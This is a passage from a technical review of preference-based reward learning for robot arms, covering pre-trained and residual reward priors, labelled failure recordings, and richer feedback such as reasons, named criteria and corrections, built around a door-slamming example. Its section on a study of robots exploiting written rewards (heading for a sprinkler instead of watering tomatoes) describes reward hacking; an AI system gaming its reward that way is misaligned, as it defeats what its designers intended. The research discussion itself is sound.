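It repeats this up to 40 times. If the model still ranks fewer than 95% of the comparisons correctly, the program switches to ordinary training. After every feedback session, the program starts again from ψ and refits all the comparisons, so the prior is just as close at the end of training as at the beginning.

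In the two-feature example, this procedure has much the same effect as the bell-shaped prior. Each correction raises both weights equally, so a model that starts at (0, 2) moves towards (1, 3). It may not get that far, because the weights (0, 2) already rank every collected pair correctly. A rule that stops training at 95% accuracy could stop immediately and leave the slam's weight at 0.

#### Twenty times fewer comparisons

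Using scripted teachers, Hejna and Sadigh gave their method a twentieth of the comparisons PEBBLE usually gets, such as 2,500 instead of 50,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole. The method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the six new tasks. On three of the six, it did nearly as well with half as many comparisons. A version that started from the pre-trained weights but did not return to them after each session generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method.

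The method reduces only the number of comparisons needed on the new task. Pre-training used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, with objects and goals in different places, and 6,000 comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in total. People didn't have to label these comparisons because the benchmark's reward functions supplied the labels, but someone first had to write a reward function for each of the ten tasks.

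The prior also helped when the new task differed from the old ones only in its target. After pre-training on ten running speeds, a simulated cheetah learned an eleventh from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE performed much worse even with 1,000. On a real robot arm, policies for reaching an unseen point stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. These are favourable cases for the prior because the right way to run or reach hardly changes with the target.

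#### Why other tasks would favour grasping

The pre-trained model most likely learned from the recordings that handles matter. For each variation, Hejna and Sadigh recorded 52 episodes with a little random noise added to the actions. In 50 of them, the arm followed one of the benchmark's scripted policies: 15 episodes used the script for that variation, 25 used scripts for other variations of the same task, and 10 used a script for a different task. The other two episodes were random. Nearly every success in the data therefore shows the task done the way one script does it. If the script reaches for the object before moving it, reaching and success always occur together, as the handle and the closed door did in the two-feature example.

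The labels probably strengthened this link. Meta-World's rewards often give credit for bringing the hand to an object, and some give credit for a grip that the task doesn't need. For example, the reward for sweeping the puck includes a term for how well the gripper encloses it. The required outcomes also vary across tasks (a drawer has to open, a window has to shut), while the approach to the object is much the same. Meta-learning keeps what many tasks share, so one would expect the prior to reward the approach.

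Hejna and Sadigh say that the prior leads the robot to interact with objects. They don't report the pre-trained model's scores for a closed gripper and an open one beside the handle, so it is less certain whether the prior favours the closed one. If the scripts had shoved objects, the same procedure would probably have produced a prior that favoured shoving.

#### Over-regularisation

Regularising a model limits how closely it fits its data, which is usually wise when there are only 100 comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh admit that pre-training can "over-regularize", as it did on Door Close. They also expect that a reward model trained from scratch would do better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

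The experiments don't test what held the model back. The returns to ψ may be the cause, though removing them made results worse on the scripted tasks. Or the comparisons may never have contradicted the prior. A closed door ranks above an open one whether or not the handle matters, so a model that overvalues the handle can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still slow the robot down.

The admission describes the pull towards the handle as a fault because the experiment measured success by whether the door closed. If a designer required the handle to be used, the same pull would help prevent slamming, and weakening it would be a mistake.

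### A fixed prior with a learned correction

A residual reward model keeps the prior as a permanent part of the reward and learns only what to add to it:

$$\hat r(s, a) = r^0(s, a) + r'_\psi(s, a).$$

The prior r⁰ never changes. The program fits the correction r′ by putting the sum r⁰ + r′ into the Bradley-Terry formula and comparing the formula's predictions with people's choices. The correction network also receives the prior's value as an input.

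The method's derivation starts from a Gaussian prior centred on r⁰, which would add a penalty of r′²/2σ² to the loss, where σ is the prior's spread. In practice, the method omits the penalty and limits the correction r′ to between −1 and 1 at each step. Enough contrary evidence could outweigh the penalty, but it cannot push the correction past the limit. This matters for anyone who wants to build in a rule about how a task is done, because if the prior scores one step more than 2 points above another, no number of comparisons can reverse their order.

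The program divides the prior by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1, so that the correction can still override the prior. This doesn't catch large values that are rare. For example, a prior might subtract 30 points for a slamming step and otherwise be 0. If one step in a thousand is a slam, the standard deviation is about 0.95, so the program leaves the penalty at 30. A designer who is certain about slams may welcome this, but nobody will be able to overrule the penalty later with comparisons.

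#### Three sources of prior

The developers tried priors from three sources.

- They wrote simple formulas by hand. The main one is minus the distance from the object to its goal, minus the distance from the hand to the object.
- They asked GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to write a reward from a description of the task and the simulator's source code. They took five answers, kept the one that ran best, and never revised it.
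- They trained a reward on 50 demonstrations, using an imitation method that learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's own. The demonstrator was a policy that had already learned the task from the true reward, which a designer with a new task would not have.

For the door task, these priors would favour different ways of moving the door. A prior based only on distance to the goal covers just the outcome, so slamming the door satisfies it quickly. Adding the hand's distance from the handle favours an arm that stays near the handle, whether the gripper is open or closed. A reward learned from demonstrations would carry over the demonstrator's way of moving, including any purposeless habits.

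The reward GPT-5 wrote for a simulated walking robot shows why a designer should audit such a prior before using it. The reward summed scores for speed, upright posture and height, with a maximum of 2. A robot standing still at the right height earned about 1. The correction first had to cancel the incentive to stand still, and learning was slower than with a hand-written prior that rewarded only staying upright.

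#### Results with scripted labels

The largest gains came when some labels were wrong. The percentages below are success rates on Button-press, in which the arm pushes a button. The "noisy" teacher chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the other two columns show results with 10% and 15% of otherwise correct labels reversed.

| Prior | Noisy teacher | 10% of labels reversed | 15% of labels reversed |
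|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written formula | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

With one label in ten reversed, the hand-written prior raised success from 16% to nearly 99%. Policies trained on a prior alone never passed 60% on this task or on unlocking a door, so the prior does not fully explain the result.

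These experiments usually used 5,000 comparisons. With far fewer, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the residual model's stayed at 85% or more with either the hand-written or the GPT-5 prior. The one test with human labels used 400 comparisons from five volunteers on Window Open, with the hand's distance from the object as the prior. The residual model learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate. It also learned to pick up a block and carry it to a goal on a real arm, with 95% success compared with 0% for PEBBLE's policies.

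When the developers pre-trained a reward model on demonstrations and then switched to comparisons, the change of loss shrank the model's updates almost to zero and it stopped learning, so they did not use this approach. Hejna and Sadigh avoided the change of loss by pre-training on comparisons too.

#### What negated priors test

One experiment reversed the prior's sign, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the object and the object for staying away from its goal. A policy trained on that prior alone learned nothing useful, but with the correction, the robot still reached 100% success on Button-press. Within 50,000 steps, the combined reward matched nearly all the teacher's choices, because the correction had learned to treat low prior values as good. On the door-unlocking task, the negated prior made learning slower than PEBBLE's.

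Comparisons can repair a negated prior, but not every bad prior. A negated prior is wrong about nearly every clip, so nearly every comparison contradicts it. In the two-feature example, it resembles a prior centred on (−1, −1), which undervalues both the closed door and the held handle. The comparisons raise the sum to 4 and the fit is (2, 2), the same as if the designer had started from zero. A prior centred on (2, 0) looks much more sensible but leaves a slam with 3 points out of 4, because the comparisons never test how the sum is split between the two features.

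#### When the prior chooses the clips

A prior also affects which behaviour people see. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a residual reward model on four simulated tasks whose written rewards are known to cause reward hacking: managing traffic, dosing insulin, setting lockdown rules and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The residual model did poorly on them, even with many comparisons.

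They explain the failure on the tomato task as follows. The robot should water every tomato, but the written reward also gives it credit for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. A robot trained on this prior heads for the sprinkler, so the teacher only compares trips to the sprinkler and prefers those that happen to pass more tomatoes. The learned correction then raises the value of the squares along that route, which makes the robot favor it even more. Because the robot never visits the other tomatoes, no comparison can show the value of watering them.

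Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that residual models did well on robot arms because their priors already moved the arm partway towards the true goal. On Door Close, a prior based only on the door's distance from the frame would do that too, but it could also make the robot slam the door in every episode. People would then choose the neater of two slams, and none of their comparisons would involve the handle.

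Training a reward model from scratch, without a prior, did not solve the tomato task either. After 1,800 comparisons, the model had learned to reward the robot every time it entered a tomato's square, although the true reward is given only for the first visit, and the robot stayed on one tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success with a repair method that compares the trained policy with a separate reference policy.

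### Recordings labelled as failures

A designer may have no idea how to write a good prior and still have plenty of bad behaviour on file. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, turn such recordings into a prior in a few steps:

1. Collect poor behaviour without rewards, such as 50,000 steps of random movement.
2. Label every step with the lowest reward the task can give, usually 0.
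3. Train the reward model to predict these labels.
4. Put the recordings in the robot's replay buffer and let it practise briefly, so that the first clips people see differ from the recordings.
5. Collect comparisons and continue as usual.

The labels are only guesses, and the method depends on their being nearly right. Muslimani and Taylor write the condition as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - r_{\min} < \epsilon$$

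for every step of a recorded segment, where ε is small. The designer can't check this without the true reward, but random movement rarely achieves anything, so it is a fairly safe choice.

They added the method to four preference-based algorithms on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and didn't significantly worsen either in the rest. For example, PEBBLE's success rate at locking a door rose from 38% to 80% with 500 comparisons. In a separate study, 16 people gave 40 or 48 answers per policy on two balancing tasks. The method again beat PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures for each task.

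#### What would happen with recorded slams

Using this method on the slam itself, by recording a few hundred slams and labelling every step 0, would work badly on Door Close. After a slam at step 20, the door is shut for the other 480 steps, so the labels would train the reward model to treat a shut door as worthless. Muslimani and Taylor tried something similar on a running task by giving the lowest label to data from a fully trained policy, and the method failed.

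The designer could instead label only the steps in which the door swings without the handle in the gripper. This leaves the reward for a shut door intact but hardly changes the total. Slamming steps already received the minimum score in the earlier per-step scoring, and the slam still totaled 470, compared with 440 for the careful closing.

The labels work only if the reward model's input includes the previously proposed record of how the door closed. The designer can then give the lowest score to every step after a slam without changing the scores of steps after a careful closing. This lowers the slam's total from 470 to −490.

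Even then, the effect may not last. If the reward model in the two-feature example starts with both weights at zero, the recorded slams keep the door's weight at 0 and don't affect the handle's, so the weights are still (0, 0) when the comparisons begin. The comparisons then raise both weights equally, to (2, 2), and a slam earns 2 points again, the same as without the recordings. Keeping the recordings in the loss while fitting the comparisons would prevent this and lead to (0, 4).

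Muslimani and Taylor had good reason to make their labels temporary. In a walking task, performance suffered when steps in the replay buffer kept their zero rewards instead of being rescored by the updated reward model. Labels that are roughly right about random movement should be replaced when better information is available. A designer who labels slams wants those labels to last, at least until people have compared some slams with grasps.

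The weights (0, 4) still overvalue holding the handle of an open door. Adding recordings of that behaviour, also labelled 0, would lower the handle's weight too. Two separate weights cannot express that the robot has to both hold the handle and close the door, so the reward model needs an input for the combination, which the same record would provide.

### No study compared manner with and without a prior

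None of these studies of robot tasks measured whether a prior changed how the robot did the task. Hejna and Sadigh come closest, remarking that the prior encourages grasping, but they measured success rates on Door Close, where slamming the door counts as success. Their curve could therefore look the same whether the prior ended slamming or had no effect on it. The work on residual models also reported success rates on its robot-arm tasks, and Muslimani and Taylor used success rates for arm tasks and true reward for walking and balancing.

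The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are relevant to reward hacking because their true reward falls when the robot exploits the written reward. On those tasks, a misleading prior was sometimes worse than no prior. But most of what the written rewards left out was part of the outcome, such as the patient's health or the cars that could not join the road. The experiments therefore don't show whether a prior can make a robot use a handle when the outcome is the same without it.

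Using fewer comparisons also isn't evidence of fewer shortcuts, and may make them harder to find. By the earlier estimate of one useful pair in 177, 4,000 random pairs would include about 23 that compare a slam with a careful closing. If a prior reduces the number of pairs to 200, only about one such comparison would remain, and the prior would determine almost all of the reward related to the handle.

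Some priors reduce the number of comparisons needed without favoring any particular way of doing the task. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the next state from the current state and action, using everything the robot had experienced. On three walking and running tasks, 50 comparisons then did as well as 500 had with existing methods. They expected this to help partly because the reward model would treat actions with similar results alike. That is an advantage for a designer who cares only about results, but on Door Close it could bring the scores of a slam and a grasp closer together, since both end with a shut door. Metcalf and colleagues measured true reward, so their results would not show this effect.

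A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train several policies on the same comparisons, using two priors that differ only in whether they reward holding the handle, and report the share of successful closings in which the gripper held it.

### Choosing a prior

The designer should base the prior on the written requirements. If a gentle push with the elbow is acceptable, a prior that favours the handle can only make the task harder, and a prior based on the door's position is enough to get the robot started. If the designer is worried about damage, the prior should penalise hard impacts. If the robot must use the handle, the designer should put that requirement into the prior instead of hoping that a model trained on other tasks learned it.

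A reward model trained on other tasks is most suitable when the new task differs from them only in its target. Before using such a model, the designer should watch the recordings it was trained on and note everything the successful episodes have in common, since any of these features may have become part of the prior. Adding a few episodes that succeed in another way, such as pushing a drawer shut with the side of the hand, would break the link between a shared feature and high reward, provided their labels are equally high.

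The strength of the prior should match how sure the designer is. A firm rule, such as a limit on force, can go into a fixed prior that comparisons cannot overturn. A prior based on a guess should be weak enough for the planned number of comparisons to correct it. With 100 comparisons in the two-feature example, that means a prior with a spread closer to 2 than to 1.

It also helps to train a policy on the prior alone and watch it. If the policy always slams the door, every comparison will be between two slams, and the designer has to supply some grasps from elsewhere. A complete Bayesian prior requires a full range of plausible rewards with probabilities attached, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note people may find hard to state. Most designers can still write one reward formula and watch the behavior it produces, which requires no statistics.

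### Noticing that the prior is wrong

The designer can quickly detect a prior that is wrong about ordinary clips by checking, before fitting anything, how often it agrees with the first 20 or 30 answers. A prior centred on (−1, −1) gives the good clip only a 12% chance of winning, but people will choose that clip almost every time. In a residual model, the designer can also check the size of the correction. If the correction soon outweighs the prior on most clips, as it did with the negated prior, the prior is contributing little and may be slowing the robot down.

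These checks miss a prior that is wrong only about how the task is done. The prior centres (0, 2) and (2, 0) both agree with every preference pair from an arm that always uses the handle, and neither needs much correction. A falling loss and a high success rate don't reveal the error either.

It does help to fit the reward model to the same comparisons from different priors. Starting from (0, 2) gives a slam 1 point, and starting from (2, 0) gives it 3. Both fits predict the person's choices equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. For a neural network, the designer can run the same check by training one reward model from the prior and another from scratch, then scoring the same recorded slam and grasp with each. This takes some computing but no more of the person's time. If the models score the slam differently, the next comparisons should show a slam beside a grasp.

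## Asking people for more than a choice

A person who picks one of two clips gives the reward model at most one bit of information, and often much less. In the two-feature example, the model already predicts with probability 0.98 that the person will prefer a good clip to a failure, so the answer carries about 0.13 bits on average. A hundred such answers add up to about 13 bits, and none of that information is about how the reward splits between the door and the handle.

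*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is limited because it offers only two options, while a rating offers any number in a range. Asking someone to also pick which of seven features decided a comparison can add up to 2.8 bits of information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates feedback on a particular behaviour from feedback on a feature, such as the position of a joint. In the door example, this distinction probably matters more than the number of bits, because "it held the handle" specifies what the comparisons left unclear.

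People can add to a choice, or replace it, in several ways:

- With a reason, they explain why they preferred the clip.
- With a judgement on a named feature, they pick the better clip in one respect, such as gentleness.
- With a correction, they take over from the robot and show what it should have done from that point.
- With a free-form comment, they can raise a criterion the designer never listed.
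- With a labelled failure, they show the reward model behaviour that deserves a low score.

### Naming the feature that mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. They worked on driving style, with a reward that was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. They modelled the answer as

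$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|)},$$

where θ_f is the weight of feature f, ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two clips in that feature, and β measures how reliably people identify the one that counted most.

In the two-feature example with β = 1, the weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all predict the same choice between a grasp that closes the door and an arm that misses it. But they give the answer "the handle" probabilities of 0.018, 0.5 and 0.982, respectively. One such answer favours (0, 4) over (4, 0) by about 55 to 1, without anyone having to film a slam.

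The person may just as easily answer "it shut the door", which is sensible but favours (4, 0) by the same 55 to 1. The follow-up question would then have strengthened the shortcut. The weights would settle near (2, 2) only if people who care about both features named each about half the time.

Basu and colleagues tested the idea with ten people, who answered 20 questions of each type. The program learned one reward from plain comparisons and another from comparisons with the follow-up question. In ten new situations, participants preferred the drive based on the second reward 74% of the time. In a pilot, people also chose between clips more consistently when they were asked the follow-up question. The fitted reliability rose from 1.6 to 5.65, so for two clips whose rewards differ by 0.5, a person would choose correctly 94% of the time instead of 69%. Part of this increase may be due to how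 the program selected pairs, since it favoured clips that differed in only a few features.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also used what people leave out. Their main task was choosing mushrooms described by six features. If someone prefers mushroom A because of its colour, the method assumes that weight played no part in the choice. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the result as a new training pair in which A still wins. With simulated answers, the method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered.

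Swapping would be risky on the door task. Suppose a person prefers the successful grasp to the miss "because it holds the handle". The method would swap the door positions and record a preference for an arm holding the handle of an open door over a slam. If the reason were "because it shuts the door", it would record the opposite. The person expressed neither preference. To prevent this, the person would have to name everything that mattered ("it shut the door by the handle"). A robot's features also depend on one another, so some swaps would describe motions that can't happen.

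Peng and colleagues measured the extra effort with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who judged every feature took longer than those who only chose a mushroom, and found the work more frustrating. Those who also described the important features in words did not take significantly longer, though a difference would have to be fairly large to show up in groups of 12. The researchers gave participants a scoring rule to apply, so the study didn't test how well people know their own reasons.

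### Turning a reason into a direction

Basu's and Peng's methods both need a fixed list of features, but ReCouPLe, which Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues present in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, does not. A person picks a clip and gives a reason in ordinary words, which a language encoder turns into a direction in embedding space.

A language encoder is a network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. ReCouPLe uses the encoder of an existing language model, T5, and leaves it unchanged. The encoder produces one vector, θ, for the task description ("close the door") and another, ψ, for the reason ("it holds the handle"). A second network, the only part that trains, converts each step of a clip into a vector of the same length and adds these up to get φ(τ).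 The clip's reward is

$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)^\top \theta.$$

The method then splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason's direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ᵀθ, which the reason covers, and r⊥ = φ⊥ᵀθ, which covers everything else.

Take a grasp and a slam that both shut the door, where the person chose the grasp "because it holds the handle". For simplicity, let the vectors have two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 2). Suppose the untrained network gives the grasp (3, 1) and the slam (1, 2):

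| Clip | Along the reason, r∥ | Everything else, r⊥ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Slam | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The totals are equal, so an ordinary reward model would have to change its scores to fit the choice, and it could do so through any feature that differs between the clips. The slam is faster, the arm is in a different posture, and the door shuts sooner. Lowering the score for speed would explain the choice just as well as raising the score for the handle.

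ReCouPLe limits these options with three loss terms.

1. The *reason loss* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from r∥ alone. With 3 against 1, it is 0.13. To reduce it, the network has to widen the gap along the handle direction.
2. The *consistency loss* keeps the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. In the strict version it is the squared difference between the two values of r⊥, here (2 − 4)² = 4. If training brings both values to 3, the totals become 6 and 4, and the grasp wins because of the handle. A looser version requires only that the gap in r∥ exceed the gap in r⊥, and adds the ordinary loss on the totals.
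3. The *ratio loss* penalises a clip if r∥ makes up more than a share α of its reward, measured by size. This prevents the network from pushing the whole reward into the reason's direction. With r∥ and r⊥ both at 3, the share is 0.5, so a limit of 0.4 would give a penalty of 0.1.

The trained reward model scores new clips with φ(τ)ᵀθ, so it needs no reasons once training is over.

The unchanged encoder limits what this method can do. Since r∥ equals (φᵀψ)(ψᵀθ)/‖ψ‖², it is zero for every clip when the reason's vector is orthogonal to the task description's, however the network changes. If the two are almost orthogonal, the reason can affect the reward only if the network produces very large vectors. Before relying on the method, a designer can compute ψᵀθ for the reasons people are likely to give.

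#### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on tasks designed to cause causal confusion. Each scene in the ManiSkill simulator contained a large cube and a small one, and the robot had to handle the large one. During training, the large cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. Each task had 1,000 training pairs, all given with the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model ranked new pairs correctly.

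| Reward model | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, each task alone | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Choices only, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Reason as an extra score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
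| ReCouPLe, loose | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

ReCouPLe reached 0.820 on Pick, compared with 0.540 for the plain model, but it learned from two tasks and the plain model from only one. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on plain choices from both tasks, which reached 0.600. With four tasks, the strict version's lead on Pick shrank to about 7 points, and it did worse than plain choices on Pull. The loose version gained almost nothing here. "Reason as an extra score", adapted from the method by Peng and colleagues, also made little difference.

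Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy on the two swapped tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the result for choices alone. So training has to stop other features from explaining the choice, as well as reward the model for agreeing with the reason.

People may not have to give a reason every time. With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, the strict version still scored 0.783 on Pick. Replacing the single stock phrase with 16 paraphrases per task raised the strict version's score to 0.867. The gap between plain choices and the strict version was wider when the model used camera images instead of exact positions. With plain choices on two tasks, the model scored 0.167 on Pick, far below guessing, which means it was mostly following colour. The strict version scored 0.707.

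Another test used background colour as the distracting feature. In one Meta-World pushing task, the preferred clips had a blue background and the others a grey one. In a second pushing task, the preferred clips had the grey background. After the colours were swapped, learning from plain choices on both tasks scored 0.367 and 0.227. The loose version of ReCouPLe scored 0.793 and 0.900, and the strict version scored 0.713 and 0.760. The clips differed in many ways and came with about nine different reasons, so the strict version was probably too severe in forcing everything outside the reason to be equal.

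#### What the reason doesn't supply

The direction for "the cube is larger" doesn't specify what a large cube looks like, so the clip network has to learn that from the clips. The colour experiment made this easier because large cubes were red in one task and blue in another, while the reason stayed the same. Size was the only feature that fitted the reason in both tasks. The background test had the same design, and the published tables include no ReCouPLe model trained on a single task.

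In the door task, if every clip labelled "it holds the handle" also shows the door closing, the network can represent the door closing along the direction meant for the handle and still satisfy all three losses. The designer needs clips in which the door closes without the robot holding the handle, such as a slam, or a second task in which the robot holds a handle for another purpose, such as opening a drawer.

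The choice of which clips to compare also matters. When a slam is compared with a grasp, both clips end with a shut door, so the strict consistency loss correctly makes everything outside the reason equal. When a grasp is compared with a miss and the same reason is given, the strict loss would also make the shut door and the open door equal, which would remove the reward for closing the door. The loose version is safer for such pairs.

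People's reasons also can't make up for a missing record of how the door closed. ReCouPLe adds up separate vectors for each step, so if its input lacks that record, it gives a shut door the same score whether it was slammed or closed carefully.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons. In the Meta-World tests, the program calculated how much each part of the written reward had contributed to the winning clip's lead, then picked a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. For Door Close, such a program would never produce "it holds the handle", because no part of the written reward covers holding the handle. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to collect.

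### Letting people choose the criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed human annotators two complete attempts by a real robot arm, side by side. The annotators named ways the attempts differed, such as speed or hygiene, and picked a winner on each. For some tasks the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, but for plating toast the annotators wrote their own.

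The toast task shows why a single choice can be hard to make. The robot was supposed to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it might pick up the toast with its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Someone choosing the better attempt overall must weigh the result against the method, and may weigh them differently on the next pair. With separate criteria, they can prefer the spatula attempt for hygiene and the other for delivery. On the door task, they could likewise credit one attempt for shutting the door, even with a slam, and another for trying to use the handle, even though the grasp failed.

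The reward model is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. It receives the name of a criterion, l, along with the video, and scores the attempt as

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_{1:i},\, l),$$

where o₁:ᵢ is everything the cameras have recorded up to moment i. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each criterion separately. Because every score depends on the history, this model can give a shut door a low score after a slam and a high one after a careful closing, which ReCouPLe's step-by-step sum can't do. If annotators call two attempts equal on some criterion, the program drops that label, so a tie doesn't push anything towards zero.

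Torne and colleagues label every recording with its score on each criterion and train the policy to reproduce the recording when given those scores, rather than to maximise a combined reward. At test time they ask for high scores. Because the policy imitates recorded behaviour, it's probably harder for the robot to drift into strange behaviour that the reward model overrates. But the recordings must contain the wanted behaviour, at least in pieces. In one simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy learned to place it quickly on the right, in about 253 steps, while policies trained on single choices took about 390.

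Success rates on the four real tasks, over 20 trials each, were:

| Training signal | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Single choices, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
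| Single choices, about as many labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Free-form criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

For toast, the annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, and the rival method got 1,492 single choices. It used the same way of training a policy, so the gap between 0.10 and 0.70 is good evidence that the content of the labels mattered and not just their number. (For folding shorts, matching the number would have cost too much, so the rival received fewer labels but more annotation time.)

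On the table-setting task, policies that learned only from success put the plates and cutlery in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. Of the behaviors in these experiments, this is the closest to slamming a door. Torne and colleagues describe the drops but don't report how often they happened, or how often each toast policy used its fingers.

Annotators produced 41 different labels for the toast task, which the researchers grouped into six topics. A single choice took about 1.85 times as long as each label, because most of the time goes to watching the videos, and that time is spread over several labels. A pair with five labels would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one choice. The annotators' criteria also changed as the robot improved. For the shorts task, they first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later judged wrinkles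 and alignment.

Letting annotators name their own criteria helps only if one of them notices the problem. An annotator who checks only that the door is closed won't write "used the handle". The designer could ask for at least one criterion about how the robot did the task, which would prompt annotators to look at its method without telling them what to find.

### Corrections

A correction is also a comparison between what the robot was about to do and what the person made it do instead. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) also used the timing of the correction. They assumed that people intervene after watching the robot's behaviour get worse, so each moment before the intervention should score higher than the next. They applied this to 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

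Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was the best way to infer where the person wanted the object to go, while the timing best predicted when a person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. A model that used both did well on each test, even for people whose corrections it had never seen. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on these scores, so it is unknown whether the robot would behave better.

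In the door task, timing could show that the approach was already wrong before contact. But a slam that takes 20 steps lasts only about a second, too short for most people to react. They would have to watch in slow motion or pause a recording.

Corrections can be hard to interpret, because a person who guides a robot's arm to the handle also slows it down and changes its path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) compared a robot that updated all its feature weights after each push with one that updated a single weight. Updating one weight at a time worked better when every weight was wrong at the start. When only one was wrong, it improved the angle of a cup but worsened the arm's distance from the table.

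More elaborate feedback doesn't always narrow down the reward further. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons rules out more possible rewards than the full set of corrections or demonstrations. A correction compares two paths from the same starting state, while a comparison can pair any two clips. The proof assumes that every possible answer is available, so someone with time to collect only 100 answers may still learn more from corrections.

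### Showing the reward model failures

Reasons and criteria describe what is wrong with a clip, but the reward model also has to detect it. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three general-purpose robot reward models against human judgements of real robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, the robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

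Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successes. They gave one of the models, which prompts GPT-5 to score a video, examples of failure in three forms. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the robot visibly missed or took the wrong object. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10% only when each failure video also came with a reward for every moment. The researchers got these rewards by sampling ten sets of scores from the model and keeping one that ranked the two attempts as a person had.

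One objection is that cameras miss force and sound, so no amount of failure video would be enough. Tian and colleagues reply that the human judges managed without those signals. Their reply is fair for a spill or a collision with a bowl, but the objection still holds for pushes, because a firm push and a damaging one can look the same on video.

#### Which failures to collect

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures on five real tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, lifting a lid off a pot, pouring, and stacking cups.

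| Source | How the failures arise | Cost per example | Collected per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | an operator moves the arm through a mistake, resets the objects and replays it on camera | highest | 5 |
| Policy attempts | an existing policy tries the task on the robot | about half as much | 20 |
| Human video | a person makes the mistake with their own hand | low, no robot needed | 20 |
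| Simulation | a program alters a successful recording inside a copy of the scene | almost nothing after set-up | 30 |

Except for the policy attempts, each total includes one success. Each example received partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The researchers used the examples to adapt a reward model called Robometer, then used the adapted versions to further train a robot policy on three of the tasks (the lid, pouring and the cups).

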